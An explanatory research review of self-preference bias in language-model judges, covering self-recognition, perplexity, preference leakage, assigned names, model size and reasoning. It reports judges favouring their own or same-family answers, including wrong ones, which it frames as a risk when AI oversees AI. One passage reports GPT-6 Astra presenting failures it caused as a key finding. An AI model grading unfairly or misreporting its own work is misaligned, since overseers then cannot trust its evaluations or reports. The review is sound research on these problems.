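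In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) tested whether Llama-3-8B could recognise its own writing before and after post-training. They showed each model a single text and asked whether the model had written it. The tuned model correctly distinguished its own writing from people's 57%, 61%, 52% and 66% of the time on four collections of texts. All but the 52% were clearly better than chance. The base model scored between 48.5% and 50.3%.

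When the researchers showed two texts together, both the base and tuned versions of the model used length as a clue to which text was their own. The tuned model correctly treated the longer text as its own. The base model's texts were also longer on two of the collections, but it took greater length as a sign that someone else had written the text. The researchers infer that the tuned model learned during post-training what its own output looks like. RLHF could plausibly teach this, because it trains a model on its own answers, but the study didn't test the stages of post-training separately.

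After the researchers cut all the texts to the same length, the tuned model could still tell its own writing from people's, but it mostly failed to tell it from other chat models'. It may recognise the style of chatbots in general rather than its own. Recognition could therefore explain why this model would prefer its own summary to a journalist's, but hardly why it would prefer its own answer to another chatbot's, which is the comparison judges usually make.

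Ackerman and Panickssery also found a pattern of internal activity that affects the model's claims of authorship. When they removed it, the share of texts that the tuned model claimed as its own fell from about 50% to below 30%. Self-written text activated the same pattern in the base model, but there it was unrelated to the model's answer. Pretraining may therefore supply part of the signal, while post-training connects it to statements such as "I wrote this". The researchers didn't measure preferences, so whether recognition causes self-preference remains untested. Removing the pattern while the model grades answers would test this directly.

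More recent evidence also shows recognition and preference occurring together. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asked nine open judges whether they had written each answer in a set. Self-preference was stronger on the answers they correctly identified as their own, especially in programming tasks. But a judge might also be more likely to identify an answer as its own if it rates that answer highly, so this doesn't show whether recognition leads to preference or the reverse.

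### Predictable text

A judge could favour its own answers without identifying them if it simply favours text that it finds predictable. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of log P(token | preceding text))

If a model gives every token in an answer a probability of 1/4, the answer's perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model. A model's own answers tend to have low perplexity because it generated them by choosing tokens to which it gave high probabilities.

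*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) tested this idea on pairs of Chatbot Arena answers that users had voted on. It sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the answers, then compared how often the judge and the voters chose each answer. Four of the six open models tested (two sizes of Vicuna, Koala and OpenAssistant) favoured the more predictable, lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did, as did Llama 2 and Llama 3 models.

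The researchers then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that didn't. When the difference in perplexity was the same, four of the six judges chose their own answers about as often as they chose other models' answers. This result fits familiarity better than self-recognition, which would have led the judges to choose their own answers more often.

OpenAssistant fits this explanation less well than the other three models. It favoured predictable text more than people did, yet it underrated its own answers compared with the human votes. The explanation also remains untested for GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference in the study, because OpenAI doesn't provide the probabilities needed to calculate its perplexity. GPT-4 agreed with the voters on 94.5% of the pairs where they preferred its answer, but on only 42.5% of those where they preferred the other.

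Later results suggest that familiarity is only part of the explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* measured self-preference on the quarter of answers most predictable to each judge, using a ratio that is above 1 when a judge favours itself. The ratio was 1.48 on programming tasks and 1.03 on health questions. Familiarity could therefore explain nearly all of the self-preference on health questions, but not on programming tasks.

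*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined judges comparing answers in different languages and found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference. At the same difference in perplexity, a judge was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one, so something besides perplexity was affecting the verdicts.

Familiarity, measured by perplexity, and self-recognition also seem to be separate signals. Ackerman and Panickssery found that whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct identified a text as its own was almost unrelated to the text's perplexity. They also found that relying on perplexity would usually have made it more accurate, because its own texts had much lower perplexity than human-written ones in most of the collections.

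A base model assigns probabilities to text, so it could favour familiar text even before tuning, but post-training would still change which text is familiar. Instruction tuning makes the demonstrated answers more probable, and RLHF, by the formula given earlier, does the same for answers with a high reward. If the reward model gives higher rewards to long, confident answers, those answers become more predictable to the tuned model. A judge that favours predictable text could then favour such answers regardless of who wrote them. This remains theoretical, since no experiment described here measured familiarity in the same judge before and after RLHF.

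### Style and shared training data

If learned habits of style cause self-preference, giving both answers the same style should reduce it. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in an attractive or humorous style. Self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points for the base model Llama-3.1-8B in the attractive style, and from 8.4 to 5.9 for the tuned model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the humorous style.

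The first result is weak evidence because this base model may have been guessing, as in the earlier comparison with its Instruct version. If the rewriting made the two sets of answers more equal in quality, a guessing judge's score would fall even though the judge hadn't changed. The tuned Qwen model gives better evidence, and most of its self-preference remained after the rewriting.

Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on the same 200,000 conversations. When the models judged each other's answers against their own, their self-preference scores were 2.1 and 1.1 points. The released Instruct versions, whose developers used different data and methods, scored 6.1 and 7.6. Sharing instruction data seems to reduce self-preference, although the comparison covers a single pair of models and the released versions had also been through other kinds of training.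 The researchers suggest that differences from pretraining may explain the remaining bias, which would fit the cross-tuning experiments described earlier.

The researchers also looked at attention, a measure of how much weight a model gives to each part of its input. Llama-3.1-8B and its Instruct version each gave their own answers more attention than the other model gave them. This could be how self-preference works inside the network, or it could be a side effect of some other difference between the answers.

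Shared data can also make a judge favour a different model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied judges that grade their "students", models trained on the judge's output. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a copy of the same base model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another.

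For a pair of judges, the researchers calculated how much better each student did with its own teacher than with the two judges on average:

surplus = (win rate from its teacher − average win rate from both judges) ÷ average win rate from both judges

The preference leakage score averages the two students' surpluses. If each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins, the other teacher gives that student 40%. Each student's average win rate is then 50%, so the score is (60 − 50) ÷ 50 = 20%.

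With Mistral-7B as the base model, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was the same with Qwen-2.5-14B. Only the pairs that included Gemini showed the effect. The score can't show which judge is responsible, because it measures the difference between the two judges. If one judge were neutral and gave each student 50%, while the other gave its own student 60%, the score would be about 10%.

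The researchers varied the relationship between judge and student for the pair with GPT-4o and Gemini:

| How the student learned | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Trained on the judge's answers | 23.6% |
| Trained on answers from an earlier student of the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Trained on answers from a close relative of the judge | 8.9% |
| Trained on answers from a more distant relative | 2.8% |
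| Trained with DPO on the judge's choices between answers | 5.2% |
| Shown four of the judge's answers in the prompt, without training | −2.7% |

Students trained to copy a judge's answers showed much more leakage than students trained on its choices with DPO. This suggests that instruction tuning is the main route for leakage, at least when another model writes the instruction data. The DPO students had first learned from human-written answers, so they would have started with less of the judge's style. In a further test, leakage rose steadily with the share of the judge's answers in the training data, and it did not disappear below any threshold.

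Self-recognition doesn't explain these results well. When the researchers asked the judges to identify their students' answers, none did clearly better than chance. A small classifier trained to tell the three students apart identified the author of an answer 82.4% of the time, so the students' texts did contain distinctive features. Rewriting the answers to neutralise their style cut leakage from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT-4o's and Gemini's students, and neutralising the format had nearly the same effect. The judges evidently reacted to features of style and format that they couldn't use to identify the author.

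Judges can also favour answers from other models in their family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, judges overrated these answers by about as much as their own. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had twelve models that can process images caption 4,500 pictures and score one another's captions. After adjusting for how high each judge's scores tended to be and how well each model wrote, they found that all twelve favoured their own captions and that models in some families favoured one another's. They suggest overlapping instruction data and reused components as reasons. Neither study varied the training data, so shared pretraining could also be responsible.

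### A name for the judge

The fourth explanation doesn't depend on the style of the answers. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models a list of positive and negative words, such as "wonderful" and "terrible", and asked them to write one of two names after each word. On its public website, GPT-4o almost always paired "GPT" with the positive words and its rival's name with the negative ones. When the researchers used the model through OpenAI's API, the preference disappeared.

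They suspected that the website's hidden instructions told the model that it was ChatGPT, while the programming interface told it nothing. They therefore added one line to the prompt, giving the model either its real name or its rival's. The figures show the share of words that GPT-4o paired in favour of GPT, where 0.5 is neutral:

| What GPT-4o was told | GPT against Claude | GPT against Gemini |
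|---|---|---|
| Public website | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Nothing | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| That it was ChatGPT | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| That it was the rival | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The preference followed the name the model was given, even when that name was false. Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly behaved the same way, but telling it that it was ChatGPT removed its preference for Gemini over GPT without reversing it. The models also favoured "Kingo", an invented model, when told they were Kingo.

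The prompt "You are not ChatGPT" didn't produce the same preference for GPT, which suggests that the preference doesn't come just from positive associations with a name. To test whether the models were role-playing, Lehr and colleagues also told them to be neutral and unbiased. This made little difference, so they concluded that role-play wasn't the explanation. That test is not very strong, because a model playing the role of Claude could follow the instruction and still describe Claude very favourably.

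Word association is very different from grading, so the researchers also asked the models to rate job candidates and AI products on a seven-point scale. When GPT-4o was given the name ChatGPT, it gave 5.17 to a candidate who praised GPT and 4.98 to one who praised Gemini. When it was given the name Gemini, the scores were 5.05 and 5.12. Across all the scenarios, ratings significantly favoured the option linked to the assigned name in 20 of 24 tests. The differences were usually below a quarter of a point, but the models' ratings varied so little that even small differences were consistent.

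None of these tests asked a model to grade its own answers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) did, and it separated the label from the real author by using both true and false labels. The average scores were:

| Real author | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 5.16 | 4.60 |
| Another model | 5.09 | 4.52 |

Changing the author label moved the score by about 0.57, while changing the real author moved it by less than 0.1. In a separate experiment without labels, self-preference was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for the quality of the work and the severity of the judge. In an earlier test by Panickssery and colleagues, swapping the labels reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on one set of articles, but made no clear difference on the other set or for Llama 2.

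Real model names can have a different effect from the words "self" and "other". In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, revealing which model had written each medical answer reduced self-preference by about 8%. One possible reason is that a judge can favour its own name only if it knows that name. When Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash through their APIs which version of Claude they were, both answered Claude 2.0.

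A judge's assigned identity can therefore affect its grading only when the prompt links an answer to the judge or the judge recognises the text as its own. Hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers removes the first link, but it would not change how familiar an answer is to the judge or how closely it matches the judge's style.

Lehr and colleagues tested only finished assistants, so it is unclear which training stage produces the effect. The models also paired words such as "me" and "myself" with good words when they had no assigned name. People tend to write about themselves favourably, so a base model could pick up that association from ordinary text, while instruction tuning would teach it to answer as the assistant named in the prompt. Repeating the word test on a base model and its instruction-tuned version would help to separate the effects of these two stages, if the base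 model could follow the format.

### A trained character

Developers also train assistants to have a particular character, meaning a stable set of dispositions and values. A judge might favour stories that express its own values, even if it doesn't recognise the author or know its own name. Garg tested this in November 2026 by having models with different trained characters score the same stories (*Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*).

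Judges with different characters gave identical stories different scores, so this kind of training can affect grading directly. But judges only slightly favoured stories by models with their own character or from their own family. Character seems to have changed the standards a judge applied to every story more than its preference for a particular kind of author. If one character makes a judge stricter on every story, the authors' rankings may stay the same, but scores from two differently trained judges are no longer comparable.

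Garg also found that judges were no better at identifying an author's character when the author came from their own model family. This doesn't support the idea that models favour others in their family because they recognise a shared character. It is consistent with the leakage experiments, in which judges favoured student models whose work they couldn't identify.

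## Whether larger and stronger judges favour themselves more

Larger models usually write better answers than smaller ones, so a large model that judged fairly would often choose its own. Suppose two judges never make a mistake, and one wrote the better answer in 80% of its comparisons while the other did in 30%. They will choose their own answers 80% and 30% of the time, so the stronger judge will look more biased although neither is. For the same reason, GPT-4's higher score than ChatGPT's on CoBBLEr's self-preference test is weak evidence that stronger judges favour themselves more.

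Some researchers get around this by using questions with known answers, so they can check whether a judge was right to prefer its own answer. Others compare only answers of about the same quality.

### Questions with known answers

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested eleven instruction-tuned judges with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters: five Qwen2.5 models, four Llama models and two Gemma 2 models. (They are not the Chen and colleagues who compared base and tuned judges for self-preference.) Each judge first answered 500 mathematics problems from MATH500, 1,000 exam questions from MMLU, and the programming tasks in MBPP+. The researchers could check every answer by comparing it with a known result or by running the code.

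Each judge then compared its answers with those of the same seven rivals, which ranged from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. Keeping the rivals the same matters because even a fair judge would choose its own answers more often against weaker ones. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and replied with A, B or a tie, without writing any reasoning. If it chose different answers in the two orders, the result counted as a tie.

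They defined three measures. Here y_J is the judge's own answer, y_G is the rival's, y* is the correct one, and the vertical bar means "given that":

self-preference ratio = P(judge chooses y_J)

legitimate self-preference ratio = P(y* = y_J | judge chooses y_J)

harmful self-preference propensity = P(judge chooses y_J | y* = y_G)

The first measure covers all comparisons, while the other two cover only mixed pairs, in which exactly one answer is correct. A judge can score high on both the legitimate ratio and harmful propensity. For example, a hypothetical judge might have the correct answer in 90 of 100 mixed pairs. If it chooses its own answer in 80 of those 90 and in 6 of the 10 where the rival is correct, its legitimate ratio is 80 ÷ (80 + 6), or 93%, and its harmful propensity is 6 ÷ 10, or 60%.

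Models that were better at a task chose their own answers more often. The correlation between task accuracy and the self-preference ratio was 0.80 on MATH500, 0.82 on MMLU and 0.77 on MBPP+. The better models were also better at picking out the correct answer, with correlations of 0.80, 0.71 and 0.90 on the same three benchmarks.

Part of the first set of correlations comes from small judges that could hardly decide between answers. Qwen2.5-3B chose its own answer in only 1.7% of the MATH500 comparisons, but this is weak evidence of impartiality because it identified the correct answer in just 54.1% of mixed pairs, which is close to guessing.

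On MATH500, more than 95% of the self-preference of Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B was legitimate. Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models favour themselves mostly because their answers are better. That is probably true of these comparisons, but a biased judge can still have a high legitimate ratio. If the invented judge above had always chosen itself without reading anything, 90% of its choices would still have been legitimate.

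The ratio also depends heavily on the rival. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own response over that of GPT-4o, a strong rival, the choice was correct 87% of the time on MATH500, but only 45% on MMLU and 40% on MBPP+.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

The harmful case is more revealing, because there a good judge should always choose the rival. These are the MATH500 results for the Qwen2.5 family, as percentages:

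| Judge | Chose its own answer, all pairs | Chose correctly, mixed pairs | Harmful propensity, average of seven rivals | Harmful propensity, GPT-4o only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 1.7 | 54.1 | 57.5 | 36.3 |
| 7B | 35.5 | 82.7 | 56.9 | 51.3 |
| 14B | 31.9 | 73.8 | 59.5 | 23.3 |
| 32B | 51.3 | 90.6 | 71.0 | 33.3 |
| 72B | 55.2 | 92.4 | 86.2 | 53.3 |

Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer 86% of the time on average when that answer was wrong and the other model's was right. Chen and colleagues see this as a safety problem, because a capable model that oversees others might reject answers that are better than its own.

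The average is less reliable than it looks because it gives all seven rivals equal weight. The 72B judge scored exactly 100% against five of them, 53.3% against GPT-4o and 50.0% against Mistral-Small, but the perfect scores are based on very few problems. Against Mistral-7B, for example, the judge was right on 98.8% of mixed pairs, so it made harmful choices on at most 1.2% of them. With 500 problems in total, that is at most six pairs.

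GPT-4o probably supplied many more such pairs, because it solves more of the problems that defeat Qwen. Against GPT-4o, the harmful propensity shows no steady trend as the judge gets larger. On MMLU, its average over all rivals rose from 53.7% for the 3B judge to 73.5% for the 72B judge, but against GPT-4o it fell from 58.7% to 20.7%.

The other families don't show a consistent effect of size either. Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B scored 32.7%, 29.5% and 34.3% on MATH500. On MMLU their scores rose with size, from 30.1% to 48.1% and 73.4%. But Llama-3.1-70B, which is as large as Llama-3.3-70B, scored only 52.2% on MMLU, and on programming it scored 67.6% against 44.1% for Llama-3.3-70B. A new release of the same size can apparently change this behaviour about as much as a large increase in parameters.

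A high harmful propensity also does less damage in a judge that is rarely wrong. The share of mixed pairs with a wrong verdict or a tie fell from 45.9% for the smallest Qwen2.5 judge to 7.6% for the largest. For someone choosing a judge for mathematics, that improvement matters more than the rise in harmful propensity.

### A mistaken belief or a preference for itself

A model can choose its own wrong answer without favouring itself. If it wrongly treats 0.11 as greater than 0.9, it will give that answer and later choose it when judging. It would make the same choice if another model had written the answer. The harmful propensity counts this judgement error as self-preference.

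The differences between rivals fit this explanation. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B always chose its own wrong answer over a correct one from Llama-3.2-1B, but did so only about a fifth of the time when the correct answer came from GPT-4o. If the judge favoured its answers only because they were its own, the rival should matter less. Llama-3.2-1B can guess the right option and explain it badly, whereas GPT-4o is more likely to give an explanation that leads the judge to the correct answer.

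To separate belief from favour, researchers need to know how the judge treats the same kind of mistake when somebody else makes it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* introduces a control of this sort, called the Evaluator Quality Baseline. For each question, it compares the judge's vote for its own wrong answer with its vote for a wrong answer from another model of similar ability:

excess = P(judge chooses its own wrong answer) − P(judge chooses the other model's wrong answer)

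The 86% reported by Chen and colleagues is an upper limit on self-preference, because they did not measure how often the judge chose a comparable model's wrong answers. If it chose those 80% of the time (an invented figure), only 6 points would count as self-preference. The paper that introduced this baseline attributes most of the self-preference in earlier experiments to the judges' uncertainty, so the true figure is probably much lower than 86%.

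Even with this control, a judge may favour its own wrong answer because it treats that answer as correct. The other model's answer can contain a different error, and a judge that treats 0.11 as greater than 0.9 won't necessarily accept an unrelated mistake. A stricter test would use another model's answer containing the same error, written in that model's own words. If the judge chose that answer as often as its own, its choice would not depend on authorship.

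Chen and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before the verdict helps. In one condition the same judges wrote out their reasoning first. In another, the judges were reasoning models that had learned from the output of DeepSeek-R1 and were built on matching Llama and Qwen models. The figures are average harmful propensities on MATH500, in per cent:

| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning first | Reasoning model |
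|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 29.5 | 22.8 | 15.3 |
| Llama 70B | 34.3 | 21.2 | 17.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.9 | 19.3 | 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.5 | 27.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 71.0 | 56.2 | 34.6 |

The comparison between the first two columns is better controlled because the model and its answers are the same in both. The reasoning models judged their own answers, so their mistakes were on different problems, probably harder ones.

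This large drop is what one would expect if mistaken beliefs were the main cause. A judge that works through the problem may solve it on the second attempt and so detect that its first answer was wrong. Reasoning helped less on MMLU, where the answer often depends on recalling a fact. Llama 8B fell from 48.1% to 41.2%, and its reasoning counterpart scored 40.2%.

### Pairs of equal quality

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used open-ended requests with no answer key and looked only at pairs of answers of about equal quality. (This is not the Yang team that traced sycophancy through training.) Twenty models each answered 100 requests, such as one for a very easy way to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took no other part, scored all 2,000 answers from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers as equal if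 their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended tying a bag of vinegar around the showerhead, and scored 9.25 and 9.375.

The matching is rough. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the gap the researchers allowed within a pair. But when three human experts sorted a deliberately difficult sample of 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality, their groups agreed with the automatic matching on 79.8% of pairs.

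Each of the twenty models then judged pairs that included its own answer, in both orders, and had to reply with a single letter. The bias score is

β = ρ − ρ₀

where ρ is the share of pairs on which the judge chose its own answer in both orders. The baseline ρ₀ comes from pairs of equal quality written by two other models. The researchers designated one of the two answers as the target and counted how often the judge chose it both times.

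LongCat-Flash-Chat, a 560-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Meituan, had the highest score, 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, −0.229, so it chose other models' answers over its own more often than the baseline would predict. Eight models had clearly positive scores and nine had negative ones. There was no clear relation between how well a model wrote and how much it favoured itself.

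Size alone can't explain the scores. DeepSeek-V3-0324 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both have 671 billion parameters, but the first scored 0.024 and the second 0.226. Whatever DeepSeek changed between the two versions affected the score more than any difference in size within a model family did in this study.

### Why a score near zero can mean indecision

The study includes two families at more than one size. The last column shows how often the judge chose the better answer on 100 clear-cut pairs, in which the scores differed by at least 2.5 points.

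| Judge | Chose its own answer both times (ρ) | Baseline (ρ₀) | Bias score (β) | Right on clear-cut pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007 | 0.007 | −0.001 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.020 | 0.080 | −0.060 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.119 | 0.271 | −0.151 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.598 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.568 | 0.416 | 0.152 | 0.81 |

The smallest Llama, Llama-3.2-3B, scores near zero because its choices almost never depended on the answers, which doesn't show that it judges itself fairly. It picked the same position in both orders on almost every pair, and it did no better than chance on the clear-cut pairs. It chose its own answer in both orders on only about seven of 1,004 pairs (0.7%), and hardly ever chose another model's answer consistently either. The larger Llamas appear to underrate themselves more as size increases.

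The definition of the baseline shows how far this goes. The target is equally likely to be either of the two answers, so a judge that chooses consistently will hit it half the time. The baseline is therefore about half the judge's rate of consistent verdicts:

ρ₀ ≈ C ÷ 2

where C is the share of pairs on which the judge chooses the same answer in both orders. For Llama-3.2-3B, C is about 1.4%. If a judge is equally consistent on pairs that include its own answer, ρ lies between 0 and C, and β can't fall below −C ÷ 2 or rise above C ÷ 2. Llama-3.2-3B could hardly have scored outside the range from −0.007 to 0.007, however vain or modest it was.

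The same limit affects the comparison of the two larger Llamas. Dividing ρ by C gives an estimate of the share of a judge's consistent verdicts that favoured itself, where 50% would be neutral. The share is about 12% for the 8B model (0.020 ÷ 0.160) and 22% for the 70B model (0.119 ÷ 0.542). By this measure the larger Llama is less biased, although its bias score is further from zero. The 8B figure is based on about 21 pairs, and the three Llamas come from different releases, so neither measure is strong evidence of a trend with size.

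The Gemma models give a better comparison because they belong to the same generation and chose consistently on more than 80% of pairs. The 27-billion-parameter model's self-preference score is 0.029 lower than the 12-billion-parameter model's, but Yang and colleagues put the standard error of a score at about 0.022, so the difference could easily be chance.

Yang and colleagues recognised the problem of indecision and counted a judge as usable only if it scored at least 0.80 on the clear-cut pairs. Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B all fall below that, which leaves only one size in each family. The cut-off is a little arbitrary for Gemma, because 100 pairs are too few to distinguish 0.78 from 0.81.

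Large models can be indecisive too. DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2 Thinking consistently chose their own answers on less than 1% of pairs, and were right on only 55% and 51% of the clear-cut pairs. Both are reasoning models, and having to answer with a single letter probably didn't suit them. Their negative bias scores (about −0.10 each) shouldn't count as evidence that strong reasoning models underrate their own answers.

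The positive scores also need caution. Yang and colleagues write that subtracting the baseline removes general preferences for length or style, but the baseline is half of a consistency rate, which can't do that. A judge that prefers headings and bullet points, and writes that way itself, will choose its own answers nearly every time against models that write plain prose, while its baseline stays at or below 0.5. Its bias score will be high even if it would have preferred another model's headings just as much. The method corrects for indecision and position, and roughly for quality as GPT-5 and Gemini judge it, but not for style.

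Asking for reasoning had a different effect here than on mathematics problems. Yang and colleagues tried it on four judges with high bias scores, and it sometimes made the bias slightly worse. This fits the idea that reasoning helps a judge find its own errors, since two equally good descriptions of the vinegar method contain no errors to find. They got better results by having the judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then taking the majority. This cut the four judges' bias scores by 31.5% on average.

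### Corrections to a model's own draft

If a model overrates its own work, it should also resist corrections to it. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested this with instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a certain word. A model wrote a draft that broke one of the instructions, and the researchers found a small edit that, according to the program, fixed the mistake without breaking any other instruction.

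The model that wrote the draft decided in the same conversation whether to accept the edit. A model from another family was given the same draft and edit in a new conversation. Neither was told that a program had approved the edit. Accepting or rejecting an edit requires the model to judge which of two versions is better, though it isn't grading in the usual sense.

Across 85 drafts, models rejected the correct edit to their own draft 15.3% of the time, while other models rejected it 20.4% of the time. The difference is −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to 2.7), so there is no sign that models defended their own drafts. When they rejected an edit to their own draft, they almost always objected to a supposed flaw in the edit, and only one of the 39 rejections was based on a preference for the original.

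Guey and Bougault acknowledge that the gap depends a good deal on how strict the comparison models were. The four author models rejected edits at nearly the same rate, between 13.7% and 17.5%, while the comparison models' rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%. The researchers also say they can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points. Assistants tend to give way when a user objects, which might have hidden some preference for their own drafts.

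The four models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B) were all mid-tier. The researchers avoided frontier models because those make too few mistakes on such instructions. The study is therefore good evidence that self-preference doesn't appear in every kind of judgement, but it doesn't show whether stronger models favour their own drafts more.

### Current frontier models

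Newer studies find some self-preference in the strongest models, though the amount depends on the measure. *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, the November 2026 study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than the rest of the panel did. One judge, Terra, scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than other judges scored them, the most severe result in the study, yet still ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers.

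These results are compatible, because a strict judge can give every answer a low score and still rank its own first. The 93.7% win rate doesn't establish self-preference, because Terra's answers may really have been the best. Comparing ranks across judges avoids both difficulties, so the study relies on it most. It doesn't rule out mistaken belief as the cause, though, because a model with an unusual view of some treatment will include that view in its answer and then rank the answer higher than the panel does.

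*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from real requests to scientific agents, corrects for strictness and quality in one step. Two of its three judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, also took the test themselves. For each of them it calculates

excess = (own score for itself − own average for others) − (peers' score for it − peers' average for others)

In an invented example, a judge gives itself 7 and other models 5, while its peers give it 8 and the others 7. The excess is 2 − 1 = 1 point, even though the judge scored itself lower than its peers did. The two judges differed on this measure, and the strictest judge on the panel was markedly less strict with itself. GPT-5.6 Sol also ranked GPT-5.6 Luna, from the same developer, second of nine models, while both other judges ranked it fourth. The researchers couldn't tell whether Sol really disagreed about Luna's quality or favoured it because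 they share a developer.

*CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to risks to children, also found that judges were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from a model in their own family. The result allows for how strict each judge was and how often each model failed.

In contrast, similar corrections removed the self-preference in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Kimi K2.6, one of its ten judges, had the largest raw gap between its scores for itself and for others, but nearly every other judge also rated its work among the best. Two judges that gave almost everything similar scores accounted for much of the rest of the raw self-preference. Individual judges still varied a lot, so a particular judge may be unfair even when the average is near zero.

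A more practical test would have models compare their own work with people's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. If one of these models preferred its own report to human work that meets the standard, that would look like harmful self-preference.

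A model that favours its own report over a better human one could still be showing poor judgement. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment from an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A model that overlooks such a flaw while writing a report will probably overlook it when grading the report. Llama-3-8B's trouble telling its own text from other chatbots' suggests that a model might also prefer the style of AI writing in general. Showing each model a rival's report with the same flaws next to the better human one would help to separate these explanations from a preference for its own work.

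## What reasoning training and training for judging change

Two kinds of training now follow RLHF or replace part of it. Reasoning training teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers, and training for judging teaches it to grade other models' text. Long reasoning made judges less likely to defend their own wrong answers to mathematics problems, probably because they caught the mistake when they tried the problem again. It is less clear whether reasoning also makes judges less swayed by padding, false claims about what the majority prefers, or the order of the answers.

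### Why reasoning could help or hurt

A judge that has to reply with a single letter may rely on whatever stands out in the prompt, such as a claim that 90% of people prefer one of the answers. If it works through the problem first, it can compare that claim with its own result.

But reasoning also gives a cue more chances to influence the answer. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that is given a question about how clocks on a fast spaceship appear from Earth. It applies time dilation and correctly concludes that they run slow. Its reasoning then mentions that the prompt marks the wrong option as recommended by "authoritative analysis", turns to what it might have missed, and ends with a different answer.

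Reasoning training could also create a new bias. Reasoning models often try an idea, write a word such as "wait", and correct themselves, so their best conclusion usually comes last. A judge trained this way might treat two answers in a prompt as a first attempt and its correction, and so favor the second.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

Qwen3 models can answer with or without written reasoning. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* compares the two modes in three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Because each model's size and training are the same in both modes, the comparison measures the effect of writing out the reasoning, not the effect of the training that taught the model to do it.

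The table shows how often the 4-billion-parameter model kept its verdict after each change, in per cent.

| Change to the prompt | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped | 83.4 | 91.3 |
| Worse answer padded | 73.9 | 83.5 |
| False majority | 86.6 | 91.8 |
| Irrelevant remark | 89.2 | 93.8 |
| Demographic label on an answer | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Author given as "ChatGPT", "Human Expert" or similar | 91.2 | 93.2 |

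On average, reasoning helped with every cue, but mostly where the judge could check the content. On reasoning problems, it raised the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped from 76.4% to 96.4%. On ordinary chat, that share was 95.3% with or without reasoning. On difficult chat comparisons, naming the author changed slightly more verdicts with reasoning than without.

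Reasoning also raised the model's accuracy on the reasoning problems from 77.1% to 96.1%. Higher accuracy alone can lower measured bias, so the cues may still influence the model as much as before. The researchers sampled replies partly at random and did not report how often verdicts changed when they repeated the same prompt, so some of the inconsistency may be noise.

Accuracy rose by about ten points on average at all three sizes (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters). The smallest model still got fewer than half of the difficult chat comparisons right. The paper gives bias results only for the largest of the three, so it can't show whether reasoning protects small judges from bias more or less than large ones.

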